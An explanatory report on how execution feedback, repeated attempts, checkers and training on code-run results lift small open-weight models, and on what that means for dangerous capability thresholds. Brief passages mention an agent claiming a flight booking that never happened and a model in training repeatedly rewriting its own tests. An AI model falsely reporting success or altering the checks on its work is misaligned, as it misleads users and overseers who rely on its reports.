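# Environment feedback, small open models and dangerous capability thresholds

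## Small open models, feedback loops and capability thresholds

A small open-weight language model is an AI model that anyone can download and run on a single consumer graphics card. Such a model often fails at a hard task when it has only one chance to answer. It succeeds more often when software lets it run its code, read the error message, change something and try again, as a programmer would. Developers and governments have begun to define levels of ability that they treat as dangerous, in areas such as hacking and biology, and to attach rules to them. If feedback brings small models closer to those levels, the rules will be hard to enforce, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

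### Open weights and model size

A language model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they store what the model has learned. The model uses them to produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model. People often call these models "open source", which is usually wrong because most releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, developed the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models.

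A company can publish the weights of a closed model at any time, but it can never take them back. While the model is closed, its developer can watch for misuse, ban users, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. These options depend on controlling access, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes their loss as permanent once the weights are released. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still has an effect after release, but people who have the weights can often reverse it.

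Open models can be any size, and the strongest are very large. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Only two closed models then ranked above it in tests by the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Mistral's Large 4 has 1 trillion parameters, as Stanciuc reported in October in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Z.AI's GLM-5.3 has a base of 700 billion parameters, according to eWeek's August article *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026).

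Models of this kind use only some of their parameters at a time. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion total parameters, of which 104 billion are active for any given token. Most of the model consists of 896 blocks ("experts"), and it uses 16 of them for each token. This greatly reduces computation but not memory, because the next token may need a different 16, so the whole set has to stay loaded. Moonshot AI stores the weights at about four bits (half a byte) each, or roughly 1.4 trillion bytes in total. Just holding them would take more than forty top-end gaming graphics cards. The model card accordingly pairs the model with a Dell data-centre server.

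For the other end of the scale, the research institute Epoch AI worked out what one gaming card can hold. Its sum has three terms:

memory needed = weights + cache + overhead

Epoch AI assumed four-bit storage, which in practice averages 0.54 bytes per parameter, and a text of about 8,000 tokens. Under those assumptions, a model with 27 billion parameters needs 13.6 gibibytes for weights, 6.6 for the cache (the model's working record of the text so far) and 2 for overhead (the memory used by supporting software). The total of 22.2 gibibytes just fits on an NVIDIA RTX 4090. The newer RTX 5090 has room for a model with about 40 billion parameters, and "small" here means anything up to roughly that size.

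The assumption about text length matters for models that work in a loop, because each error message and new attempt makes the text longer. Epoch AI puts the cache at 15 gibibytes for 20,000 tokens. With a cache that size, the RTX 5090 would hold only about 25 billion parameters by the same arithmetic. There are ways to shrink the cache, and some newer designs need less of it. In Qwen3.8-27B, for example, a small model that Alibaba's Qwen team released in 2026, three out of every four layers use a form of attention whose memory does not grow with the text. The model is also "dense", meaning that all 27 billion parameters are active for every token.

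Parameter counts are a poor guide to ability across model generations. Alibaba Cloud reported that Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, beat the older Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on all the major coding benchmarks. The older model has 397 billion parameters, nearly fifteen times as many, of which 17 billion are active.

A model's size still affects who can misuse it. Tse and colleagues argue that serving and adapting the largest open models takes so much computing power and skill that the risk comes mainly from well-resourced actors. Renting access to a hosted model weakens this argument a little. AISI estimated that one very long test run, of 100 million tokens, would cost $46 on the large open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek's V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. But the host can monitor a renter's use and refuse requests, which no host can do when someone runs a small model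 on their own gaming graphics card.

### Agents, scaffolds and checkers

An agent is a model that uses tools to act in several steps and sees the result of each one. The scaffold, which many developers call a "harness", is the software that runs this loop and supplies the tools, memory and instructions.

Suppose a user asks for a function that returns the average of a list of numbers. The model writes one that divides the sum of the numbers by their count. The scaffold saves the file and runs three tests. Two pass. The third uses an empty list, for which the user wants zero, and the program stops with a division-by-zero error. The scaffold adds the error message to the model's input, and the model writes a line to handle empty lists. All three tests pass when the scaffold runs them again, and the loop ends.

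The error message is environment feedback, which is information that comes from carrying out an action. If the scaffold had only asked the model to recheck its code, the model might have noticed the empty list or might have judged the code correct, but it would have had no outside evidence for either conclusion.

In this example, the tests also serve as the checker, which is whatever decides whether an attempt has succeeded. (Papers often say "verifier" or "grader".) A good checker is based on what happened, not on what the agent reports. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking agent that may write that it has booked a flight, but succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database. The same guide describes SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs in which a repair passes only if it fixes the failing tests and breaks none of the others.

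A user with a good checker can have a model make fifty separate attempts at a task, without giving it any feedback, and keep whichever one passes. Researchers measure this kind of success as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Pass@k rises with k even if the model learns nothing from one attempt to the next, so a rising score over many attempts does not prove that the model learned from its errors.

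Almost any agent score measures the model and its scaffold together, as Anthropic stresses, so the same weights may score differently in another scaffold. Feedback can also shape a model before anyone uses it, during post-training. Post-training is further training of an existing model, by imitation of good examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The results of running code can supply the reward. Qwen advertises "better handling of environment feedback" as one of the improvements in Qwen3.8-27B. This claim describes an effect of training on the model itself, which would hold in any scaffold.

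### Capability thresholds and compute thresholds

A capability threshold is a rule triggered by what a model can do, as shown by tests or expert judgement. It is a dangerous capability threshold when the ability could cause serious harm. Usually, if a model has the ability, the rule requires its developer to add a specified protection or hold the model back. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Thresholds of this kind are common in such frameworks.

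Tse and colleagues distinguish red lines, which mark unacceptable outcomes in areas such as cyber offence and biological threats, from yellow lines, which are early-warning indicators at which a developer should step up its safety measures. They want pre-release tests to trigger action sooner for open-weight models, because these models will lack safeguards that would reduce some of the risk in a closed model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) makes a related proposal for tiers of openness based on demonstrated safety and the risk in context.

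Bengio and colleagues describe several companies that released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Such decisions depend heavily on elicitation, the effort to draw out the most that a model can do. Giving the model a feedback loop is part of that effort. A model that falls short of a threshold when it has to answer in one go may clear it with tools and a few retries, and a developer who tested only the bare model would miss this. AISI thinks its own results slightly understate what open models can do because it did no tuning specific to them.

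Some AI laws rely on a compute threshold, which, unlike a capability threshold, is triggered by the amount of computation used to train a model. A developer can estimate that amount before training starts, and nobody has to agree on what to test. But training computation is only a proxy for capability. A feedback loop can improve a model's performance by using extra computation each time the model works on a task, which adds nothing to the training total. Adding a loop can therefore move a model past a capability threshold without changing its weights or which side of a compute threshold it is on.

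### Three comparisons

Claims about feedback and small models tend to mix three comparisons that need different evidence. The first is between a small model in a feedback loop and the same model without the loop. The second is between a small model in a loop and a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its date) in the same loop. The third is between a small model in a loop and a fixed level of danger. The following sections address each comparison separately.

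Measuring the effect of environment feedback requires running the same model on the same tasks with and without it. Model cards rarely report this comparison, and their scores are easy to misread. On DeepSWE 1.1, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, Qwen reports a score of 13.3 for Qwen3.6-27B and 42.2 for Qwen3.8-27B, a model of the same size. Both ran in the same scaffold with the same access to feedback, so the threefold gain comes from the newer model rather than from access to feedback. Some of the gain may well reflect training on feedback, but the two scores don't show how much.

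Model cards are more useful for measuring how far a small model is behind the frontier. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on technical tasks at a command line, Qwen3.8-27B scores 73.0. Moonshot AI lists 88.3 for Kimi K3 and 88.0 for Claude Fable 5, a closed Anthropic model that was at the frontier in July 2026. On DeepSWE, Qwen3.8-27B scores 42.2, Kimi K3 67.5 and Fable 5 70.0. The scaffolds were not all the same, but Qwen3.8-27B and Fable 5 both used versions of Terminus on Terminal-Bench, so those two scores are fairly comparable. All three models had a feedback loop, yet Qwen3.8-27B was still 15 points behind Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench and nearly 28 behind on DeepSWE, and the frontier has moved since.

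None of this shows whether a small model has become dangerous. In a hypothetical test where experts place the danger level at 60 points, a small model answering once scores 40 and a frontier model scores 65. If the same feedback loop adds 22 points to each, the small model rises to 62, above the danger level, and the frontier model rises to 87. The gap is still 25 points, so someone who tracks only the distance to the frontier will report no change. If both models started lower, a loop that helps weak models more than strong ones could close most of the gap while leaving both below 60.

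A similar confusion already surrounds large open models. In September 2026 Anthropic claimed that GLM-5.3 had hacking abilities in the class of its own closed model Mythos (Ahmed, 2026, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*). In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks. Anthropic's claim is about the model's level of ability, while Epoch AI's estimate is about its distance from the frontier, and converting one to the other requires knowing what the frontier could do at each date. Neither is evidence about a model small enough to fit on a gaming graphics card.

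AISI treats the lag between a frontier model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it as time for defenders to prepare. People with access to the best closed models can act before the same abilities spread without the same safeguards. If they use that time well, a given attack skill will do less damage when it arrives. A "fixed" level of danger therefore doesn't move when a new frontier model comes out, but it can move as society becomes more or less resilient, which Tse and colleagues count among the things that determine how risky a capability is. By the time a small model reaches last year's dangerous level, defenders may have repaired some of the systems it could be used to attack, but many others will be unchanged.

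## How running, checking and retrying raises success

When a model fails at a task and succeeds on a later attempt, the error message may have helped, or the model may have needed only another attempt. Comparing a feedback loop with a single attempt measures both effects together. The distinction matters for small models because recent experiments suggest that extra attempts account for much, and sometimes all, of their improvement. Extra attempts help little without a good checker to identify which one worked.

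### Revising after a failed run

*On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (Adnan and Kuhn, 2026) gives the example of a function that should add up the even numbers in a list but tests for odd ones. It runs without error but returns the wrong total. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, it would return 4 instead of 6.

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, add an explanation step to the basic loop of running, testing and retrying. When a program fails its unit tests (short checks that compare its output with the right answer), the model briefly explains the fault and then writes a new version, usually in the same reply. An agent working on a real code base goes through the same cycle, but it has to find the faulty file first and may run dozens of commands before it submits a repair.

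How much a failed run can reveal depends on the type of failure. A crash usually produces a message with the line where things first went wrong. A wrong total is less informative, because the test reports the same failed comparison wherever the mistake is. Adnan and Kuhn express this in bits of information. If L is the unknown location of the fault and I is the information that feedback carries about it, then

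I(L; pass or fail) ≤ I(L; output) ≤ I(L; trace)

where the trace is a record of the variables' values as the program ran. A bare pass or fail carries at most one bit, and usually far less. Picking the right repair from 1,000 equally likely ones takes about 10 bits, and trying a single repair that fails supplies roughly 0.0014. These are limits on what a model could learn from feedback, and a model may well learn less.

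A model that only rereads its own work gets no new information. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked the models of that time to review their answers, list any problems and answer again. On school maths problems, OpenAI's GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. The older GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on a multiple-choice test of common sense. The models could not reliably tell their right answers from their wrong ones, so they changed some right answers to wrong ones.

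In the same experiment, a little outside help was enough to reverse this. When Huang and colleagues used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5%. The model retried only its wrong answers, with no hint about what the mistakes were. On the 200 questions in the GPT-4 sample, it gained four right answers with this signal and lost thirteen without it. This method has little practical use when it requires already having the correct answers. Programming is unusual because tests can supply a similar signal before anyone has a solution.

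Models have become better at checking their own reasoning since 2023, so the size of those losses is out of date. The losses also depended on how the prompt was worded. With the best of three prompts, GPT-4 Turbo lost only half a point on the maths problems after one round, though no prompt produced a gain.

Each repair based on outside feedback uses up an attempt that could have gone to a fresh sample, meaning a new answer to the original question without sight of the failure. Olausson and colleagues compared repair with fresh sampling, giving each the same number of attempts. They used GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Code Llama 13B, an open-weight model small enough for consumer hardware. Repair beat fresh samples by up to 8% in relative terms for GPT-4 on a set of harder programming problems, and by up to 10% for Code Llama on easier ones. Often it gained nothing, especially with few attempts. Repair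 worked better when the model started from many different programs: ten starting programs with one repair each did 5% better than the same number of fresh samples, while two starting programs with ten repairs each did 3% worse. Poor diagnosis of their own bugs evidently held back the models of 2023, since the share of GPT-4's repairs that passed rose from 33.3% to 52.6% when human programmers wrote the explanations.

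Newer small models do better. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models up to five attempts at short Python problems, showing them the error message after each failure, and every model improved. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B went from 67.1% to 76.8% on the HumanEval benchmark and from 55.6% to 71.6% on the similar MBPP. Most of the gain came in the first two rounds of repair. On HumanEval, the models fixed about 77% of errors such as an undefined variable name but only about 45% of wrong outputs, as expected from Adnan and Kuhn's argument.

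These gains are measured against a single attempt, so they include the benefit of extra chances. For four of the models, Arimbur also drew five fresh samples. Three of the results on HumanEval are:

| Model | One attempt | Five attempts with error messages | Five fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1% | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.8% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9% | 93.3% | 90.9% |

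Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better with fresh samples, generated without the error messages, while Llama 3.3 70B did slightly better when it used the messages to repair its code. Llama 3.1 8B fixed 29.6% of the problems it had first failed, Qwen3 32B fixed 40.0% and Llama 3.3 70B fixed 60.7%. This suggests that stronger models make more use of feedback. If so, letting models retry with feedback could widen the gap between small and large models. However, the fresh samples used a setting that makes a model's answers more varied and the repairs did not, which may have affected the comparison. Repair used between 11% and 54% fewer tokens in every case.

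### How errors accumulate and repeat

Small risks of error add up over a long task. If each step succeeds with probability a, and any failed step ruins the result, then all n steps succeed with probability a^n. At 98% per step, a 50-step task succeeds only 36% of the time. Adnan and Kuhn use these figures for a model that tries to work out line by line what a program would do. If the model runs the program and records the values, it can look them up rather than guess at each step.

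The same arithmetic shows how much a feedback loop can help an agent that issues 50 commands. If the agent notices and repairs half of its failed steps, each step becomes effectively 99% reliable, and the whole task succeeds about 60% of the time. If it repairs nine failures out of ten, the task succeeds about 90% of the time. These figures assume that steps fail independently, which is optimistic because an agent that has misunderstood how a program works will tend to make one wrong change after another.

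*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how much accurate feedback helps an agent repair real bugs from SWE-bench Verified. The agent, running the large open-weight model MiniMax-M2.1, fixed 68.4% of the bugs when its commands actually ran. The same agent fixed at most 60.2% when a language model predicted what the commands would have printed. This gap of at least eight percentage points would probably have been larger if the predicting model had not been able to see the correct repair.

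A small model may have accurate feedback and still fail to act on it. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) tested the parts of a repair loop separately. The models were versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, running on one consumer graphics card with six gigabytes of memory. Each model had up to eight retries on each of 378 short Python tasks. In one condition, the model tried again from the original question. In another, it saw its failed program and was told only that it was wrong. A third condition added the failing input, the expected output and the actual output, and a fourth also asked for a diagnosis in words before the repair.

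The 1.5B model solved 56.6% of the tasks at the first attempt and 68.8% with retries and real test output. The test output added nothing measurable, because retries with only the bare failure notice also reached 68.8%. Seeing the failed program did harm, since trying again from scratch reached 74.9%. A developer who compared only the first two numbers would wrongly credit feedback with the 12-point gain. Fresh attempts also came out ahead at 3B. At 7B, the four conditions finished between 80.2% and 82.8%, too close to separate.

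Verma attributes the harm to anchoring, because a model that sees its failed program tends to produce almost the same program again. Models did this in 33% to 68% of retries that showed the failed program, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh retries. Anchoring does the most harm when the first attempt is poor. DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, which solved only 20.1% of the tasks at first, lost 13.8 points from seeing its failed programs, while Qwen's 7B model, which solved 70.9%, lost 1.9. Adding solved examples of other tasks to the prompt had no clear effect, so the longer prompt probably did not cause the harm.

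If that pattern holds, the much stronger small models of 2026 should lose little on tasks this easy. They might still lose on tasks hard enough that their first attempts are poor again. Six data points from models released in 2023 and 2024 are not enough to confirm the pattern, and the tasks were all single functions.

The evidence on test output is mixed. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), which also studies small code models, argues that repair feedback helps because of the executed test, not because the model sees the failed code again. This agrees with Verma about the failed code but not about the test. Both treat fresh samples as the right baseline for repair.

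Somewhat larger models also get stuck. Adnan and Kuhn gave Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters an initial attempt and five repairs. On BigCodeBench, a set of more practical programming tasks, 28% of the retries contained exactly the same code as before. The researchers then collected 1,014 failures from the four models and gave each one six fresh attempts, which solved 227 (22.4%). The test was one-sided, because they didn't give the repair loop a second chance at tasks that fresh attempts had failed, but it shows that many of the loop's failures were on tasks within the model's ability.

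Richer feedback reduced the repetition. When Adnan and Kuhn wrote the recorded values next to the relevant lines of code, exact resubmissions fell to 8%, and the models solved 299 of the 1,014 tasks, or 29.5%, although the paper's abstract gives 26.7%. The advantage over fresh attempts was larger for the 72B model, which solved 58 tasks with these traces and 34 with fresh attempts, than for the 7B model, which solved 93 and 84. Traces gave no advantage on the competition problems in LiveCodeBench, where retrying with them solved 22 tasks and fresh attempts solved 29. A trace can expose a slip such as a wrong condition, but it helps much less when the model has chosen the wrong algorithm, because the program then runs exactly as planned.

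Agents that use tools also repeat their mistakes. *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (2026) cites a report that smaller models often repeat an invalid call after an execution error. Models can also change too much. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), most models rewrote large parts of a program where a small change would have been enough, even though they had access to the tests and error messages. In both cases, the model has not used the error to find the fault.

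### Repeated attempts

Fresh attempts have simple mathematics. If a model solves a task with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. So

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

At 5% per attempt, 20 attempts succeed at least once 64% of the time.

Researchers do not know p and have to estimate pass@k from recorded attempts. The usual estimator, which Arimbur applies to the fresh samples, takes n attempts of which c succeeded:

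pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. If one of ten attempts succeeded, half of all possible sets of five include it, so pass@5 is 50%. Putting 10% into the simpler formula would give 41%. Researchers avoid that shortcut because it gives too low a figure on average.

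A benchmark's average success rate doesn't show how much success varies between tasks. Suppose a model succeeds 10% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half. Its average is 5%, but 20 attempts at each task would solve only about 44% of the tasks, and no number of attempts could solve more than 50%.

Measured curves often fall between these cases. Brown and colleagues, in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), found that the formula

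pass@k ≈ exp(a k^−b)

fits many of them, with a negative and b positive. The value of a fixes the score at one attempt, and b sets how quickly the score rises. For a model that starts at 5%, a is about −3.0. The last column below uses b = 0.5 as an illustration.

| Attempts | Every task at 5% | Half at 10%, half at 0% | Fitted form, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 20% | 26% |
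| 20 | 64% | 44% | 51% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% | 74% |

The fitted curve rises slowly because real benchmarks contain many tasks with success rates close to zero, which the model solves one by one as attempts accumulate. The curve always approaches 100%, so it cannot account for tasks that a model will never solve. Anyone who fits it to a few dozen attempts and extends it to thousands is assuming that no such tasks exist.

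Retrying helps less when some problems are much harder than others. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeds on 27% of its attempts at a set of 128 maths problems. If the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them, but they solve only 61% because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. Adding a second model has limited benefit because models tend to fail on the same problems. For example, 26 of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified were not fixed by any of 175 agent systems.

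A model that almost never solves a problem may still solve it if it tries enough times. Over thousands of attempts, the same small model produced at least one correct answer to 98% of the maths problems. A user who could recognise the correct answers would have a very capable, though slow, model. When Iyengar instead chose the most common answer to each problem, the score stayed near 43%.

### When the checker makes mistakes

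Suppose a checker accepts every right answer but also accepts a share f of the wrong ones. Each attempt is then right and accepted with probability p, or wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. The user stops at the first accepted answer, which is right with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula, so more retries raise the chance that some answer is accepted but not the chance that the accepted answer is right. With f at 5%, the first accepted answer is right 51% of the time for a model that succeeds on 5% of attempts, and 95% of the time for one that succeeds on 50%.

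Iyengar derives the exact chance of ending up with a right answer after N attempts. It also allows for a checker that rejects some right answers and accepts only a share t of them:

success = (tp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where s = tp + (1 − p)f

Here s is the chance that the checker accepts any given attempt. For the 5% model, with t at 100% and f at 5%, 20 attempts end in a right answer 45% of the time and in a wrong answer that the checker accepts 42% of the time. In the remaining 13%, the checker accepts nothing. A perfect checker would give 64% right answers and no wrong ones.

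Uneven task difficulty makes this worse, because any answer the checker accepts on a task the model cannot solve is wrong. In the earlier benchmark, the model succeeds 10% of the time on half the tasks and never on the rest. With unlimited attempts and f at 5%, the user gets right answers to about 34% of the tasks and wrong answers that passed the checker on all the others. The easier tasks tend to pass early, so later attempts go mostly to tasks the model cannot solve, and a late pass is more likely to be wrong.

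Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this on real models. They used the original HumanEval tests as the checker and a much larger set of tests to identify which accepted programs were correct. Weaker models' accepted programs failed the larger set more often. For some models, this happened so often that even unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general model for much of 2024.

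When Stroebl and colleagues counted the harm done by wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten. If accepting a wrong program did four times as much harm as accepting a right one did good, the best number was five or fewer for each of the four models they examined this way. If the harm was great enough, it was best not to try at all. The result depends on who bears the harm. Someone who can easily discard failures has little reason to stop early, unlike a company that has to deal with the bugs in a program it ships.

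On the same benchmark, Iyengar found that the tests accepted 31% of the wrong programs from GPT-4o but only 1.5% of those from Vicuna, an early 7B model. This is compatible with the result from Stroebl and colleagues, who measured the share of passing answers that are wrong. A strong model's mistakes are subtler and pass more often, but it makes far fewer of them. In the formula, a model with p at 90% and f at 31% has 97% of its accepted answers right, while a model with p at 10% and f at 5% has only 69%. Because the checker's error rate depends on the model, a user who switches to a stronger one has to measure it again.

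Checkers vary widely in quality. Software that verifies mathematical proofs does not accept false ones, and security exercises that require finding a hidden string are nearly as reliable. Human-written unit tests miss some bugs, and tests that a model writes for its own program are weaker still. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes these model-written tests as noisy and tied to the incorrect code they came with. If the model has misread the task, its tests may well repeat the mistake.

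Another language model can act as judge, but in Iyengar's data, adding more judges helped on one benchmark and not on another. On a set of maths problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Taking a majority of nine verdicts instead of one raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and left the final score almost unchanged. On a set of difficult science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and using nine verdicts raised the score by up to 4.8 points.

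A strict checker can also lower the success rate by rejecting correct answers. Iyengar reports that a coding agent fixed 32.5% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified with one attempt and no checker. When a model screened its repairs, the rate fell to 25.1%, because the agent could not try again after a rejection.

Choosing well among several attempts can raise success substantially. Sun and colleagues raised a post-trained 32-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 55.0% to 68.2% by generating eight repairs for each bug and submitting the one ranked highest. To rank the repairs without running them, they used a second model trained on records of real test runs. It read each repair and predicted a test report and a verdict three times, and the repair with the highest average was submitted. Real tests then determined the final score.

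The 13-point gain overstates what an ordinary user could get. As Sun and colleagues describe in their appendices, the ranking model's input includes the reference repair and the benchmark's own evaluation tests. Someone with an unsolved bug has neither. Two other ranking models, which scored only the record of the agent's work, reached 59.4% and 59.6% with the same number of attempts, a gain of about four and a half points. A ranker can only choose among the repairs it receives, so the small model must have produced a correct repair in its eight attempts for at least 68.2% of the bugs. An ordinary user would lack a way to recognise which repair was correct.

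*SWE-Replay* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) had agents make ten attempts at each bug and chose among them without an answer key. It discarded any repair that broke the project's existing tests and took a majority vote among the rest. Its new feature was reusing earlier work. After the first attempt, each new one had an even chance of starting from scratch or resuming partway through an earlier attempt. The software favoured resuming from points where the agent had looked at rarely visited files and reasoned at length. It restored the project to its state at that point and let the agent continue differently.

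This cut costs on SWE-bench Verified by between 11% and 17% in all five combinations of model and scaffold. Accuracy changed much less. Mistral's Devstral-Small-2, an open-weight model with 24 billion parameters, went from 62.2% to 63.2% in one scaffold and from 63.2% to 65.0% in another. The largest gain Ding and Zhang report on this benchmark is for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rose from 58.0% to 60.2%, a relative gain of 3.8%.

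Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a frontier model in late 2025, scored between 75.4% and 75.8% in the same two scaffolds. It still scored 11 to 13 points higher than Devstral-Small-2 when both models had the same number of attempts and the same method of choosing among them.

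## Training small coding models on the results of running code

A feedback loop helps a model only while the loop is running, but post-training can make part of the benefit permanent. The model attempts thousands of programming tasks on machines that run its code, a checker marks the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. In early 2026, research groups used versions of this method to raise small open-weight models' scores on SWE-bench Verified from as low as 6% to above 60%. Most of the rise came from copying larger models, and the benchmark overstates how close the small models are to the frontier.

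### How training uses the checker

A training task has the same parts as a task in SWE-bench Verified: a snapshot of a software project, a description of a bug or missing feature, and two sets of tests, one to check the repair and one to check that what already worked still does. On the benchmark, the agent never sees these tests. It can run the project's existing tests and any it writes, so the feedback it gets while working is weaker than the final test results.

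These tasks take a lot of work to build because every project needs its own working installation. In *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to install the projects, write missing tests and describe the tasks. Their system, Scale-SWE, produced 100,000 tasks from 6 million pull requests (proposed code changes) in 5,200 projects. Four doctoral students checked 100 tasks chosen at random and found 94 sound.

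In imitation, a stronger model called the teacher attempts such tasks, and the small model learns to reproduce the teacher's reasoning and commands. The small model also reads the environment's replies, such as error messages, but developers usually train it to reproduce only what the teacher did next.

In reinforcement learning, the small model learns from its own attempts. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Master*, had their model try each task four times. An attempt earned a reward R of 1 if it passed every test and 0 if it did not. The training then compared each attempt with the others at the same task:

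advantage of an attempt = its R − average R of the other attempts

If one of four attempts passes, it has an advantage of 1 and each failure has an advantage of −1/3. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempt more likely and those in the failures less likely. If all four pass or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Reinforcement learning therefore needs tasks the model can already solve sometimes, which is a good reason to start a weak model on imitation.

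### What comes from the teacher

Scale-SWE used imitation alone. Zhao and colleagues started with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, which has 30 billion parameters (3 billion active) and scores 22.0% on SWE-bench Verified. The teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, made five attempts at each of 25,000 tasks. The small model trained on the 71,498 attempts that passed all the tests, and its score rose to 64.0%.

The environment gave the teacher feedback while it worked and filtered out its failed attempts. But the small model never learned from its own mistakes, and it copied its skill from a much larger model that scores 73.1% on the same benchmark. The choice of tasks also mattered. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the procedure with two older collections of tasks, the model reached 54.8% and 54.6%, so the older tasks were enough for about 33 of the 42 points gained.

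The starting point also flatters the gain. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct is a general-purpose model, and Qwen's own coding version of the same size scores 51.6%.

SWE-Master used both methods, so its results show roughly how much each contributed. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a small model from 2024, initially scored 6.2%. Imitating successful attempts by two large open-weight models raised its score to 57.8%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 61.4%. Imitation accounts for nearly 52 points of the 55-point gain. In a 4-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning added more, raising the score from 27.6% to 33.4%.

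This split probably understates what a model can learn from the environment, because reinforcement learning came second, after imitation had already made the easier gains. Song and colleagues also list two 32-billion-parameter models that other groups trained by reinforcement learning without a teacher's attempts; these score 39.4% and 42.2%. Both started from Qwen3-32B. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 scores 17.3% in the same scaffold. Small models can evidently learn a good deal from running code and being rewarded for success, but so far they have done better with a strong teacher.

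Reinforcement learning also made SWE-Master work longer before submitting a repair. The model had tended to submit fairly early after imitation alone, but it now ran more commands, edited more often and frequently used 120 to 140 of its 150 permitted steps. At first, about a fifth of its training attempts reached the limit without submitting anything, often because the model kept rewriting its own tests. Of those unfinished attempts, 24.3% already contained a correct repair. Song and colleagues began submitting whatever the model had at the limit, for half the usual reward, and training became stable.

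Companies that release small models tend to mix these methods. Willison (2026) noted one such model, Meta's Muse Glimmer-30B, on 10 August in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*. It first learned from the outputs of a larger Meta model, Muse Spark. According to Verdict, its post-training then combined imitation, reinforcement learning and a method in which the small model makes the attempts and the teacher model guides its corrections. Readers cannot tell from such a model's final scores how much running code contributed to its performance.

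### Training without execution, then with it

Ludwig and colleagues at NVIDIA came closest to isolating the effect of running code. They trained versions of Qwen2.5-Coder in two stages, using the large open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-480B as the teacher in both.

In the first stage, SWE-ZERO, the teacher could read, search and edit a project's files but could not run its code. The researchers discarded the 35% of attempts in which it tried to run code anyway. After further filtering, they kept 300,000 attempts at 150,000 tasks. No checker had graded these attempts, because the code had not been run.

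The second stage, SWE-HERO, added about 13,200 attempts in which the teacher had a working installation and could run tests. The researchers kept these attempts whether or not the final repair was correct, so the small model learned a way of working that included testing, partly from attempts that failed.

| Model size | After SWE-ZERO | After SWE-HERO | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 46.8% | 52.7% | 5.9 |
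| 14 billion | 54.5% | 60.8% | 6.3 |
| 32 billion | 57.5% | 62.2% | 4.7 |

The first column is more surprising. SWE-ZERO's 32B model trained on examples that involved no code execution, yet it reached almost the same score as SWE-Master did by imitating only attempts that had passed their tests. Both started from the same weights, though SWE-ZERO used many more examples. The teacher's own training probably included the results of running code, so some feedback may have reached the small model indirectly.

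Each example with execution seems to be worth more than one without. When Ludwig and colleagues skipped the first stage and trained the 32B model only on the 13,200 SWE-HERO attempts, it scored 55.7%, not far below the result from 300,000 attempts without execution. Training on the cheaper attempts without execution first added 6.5 points to that score, which is more than the second stage added to the score from the first stage alone.

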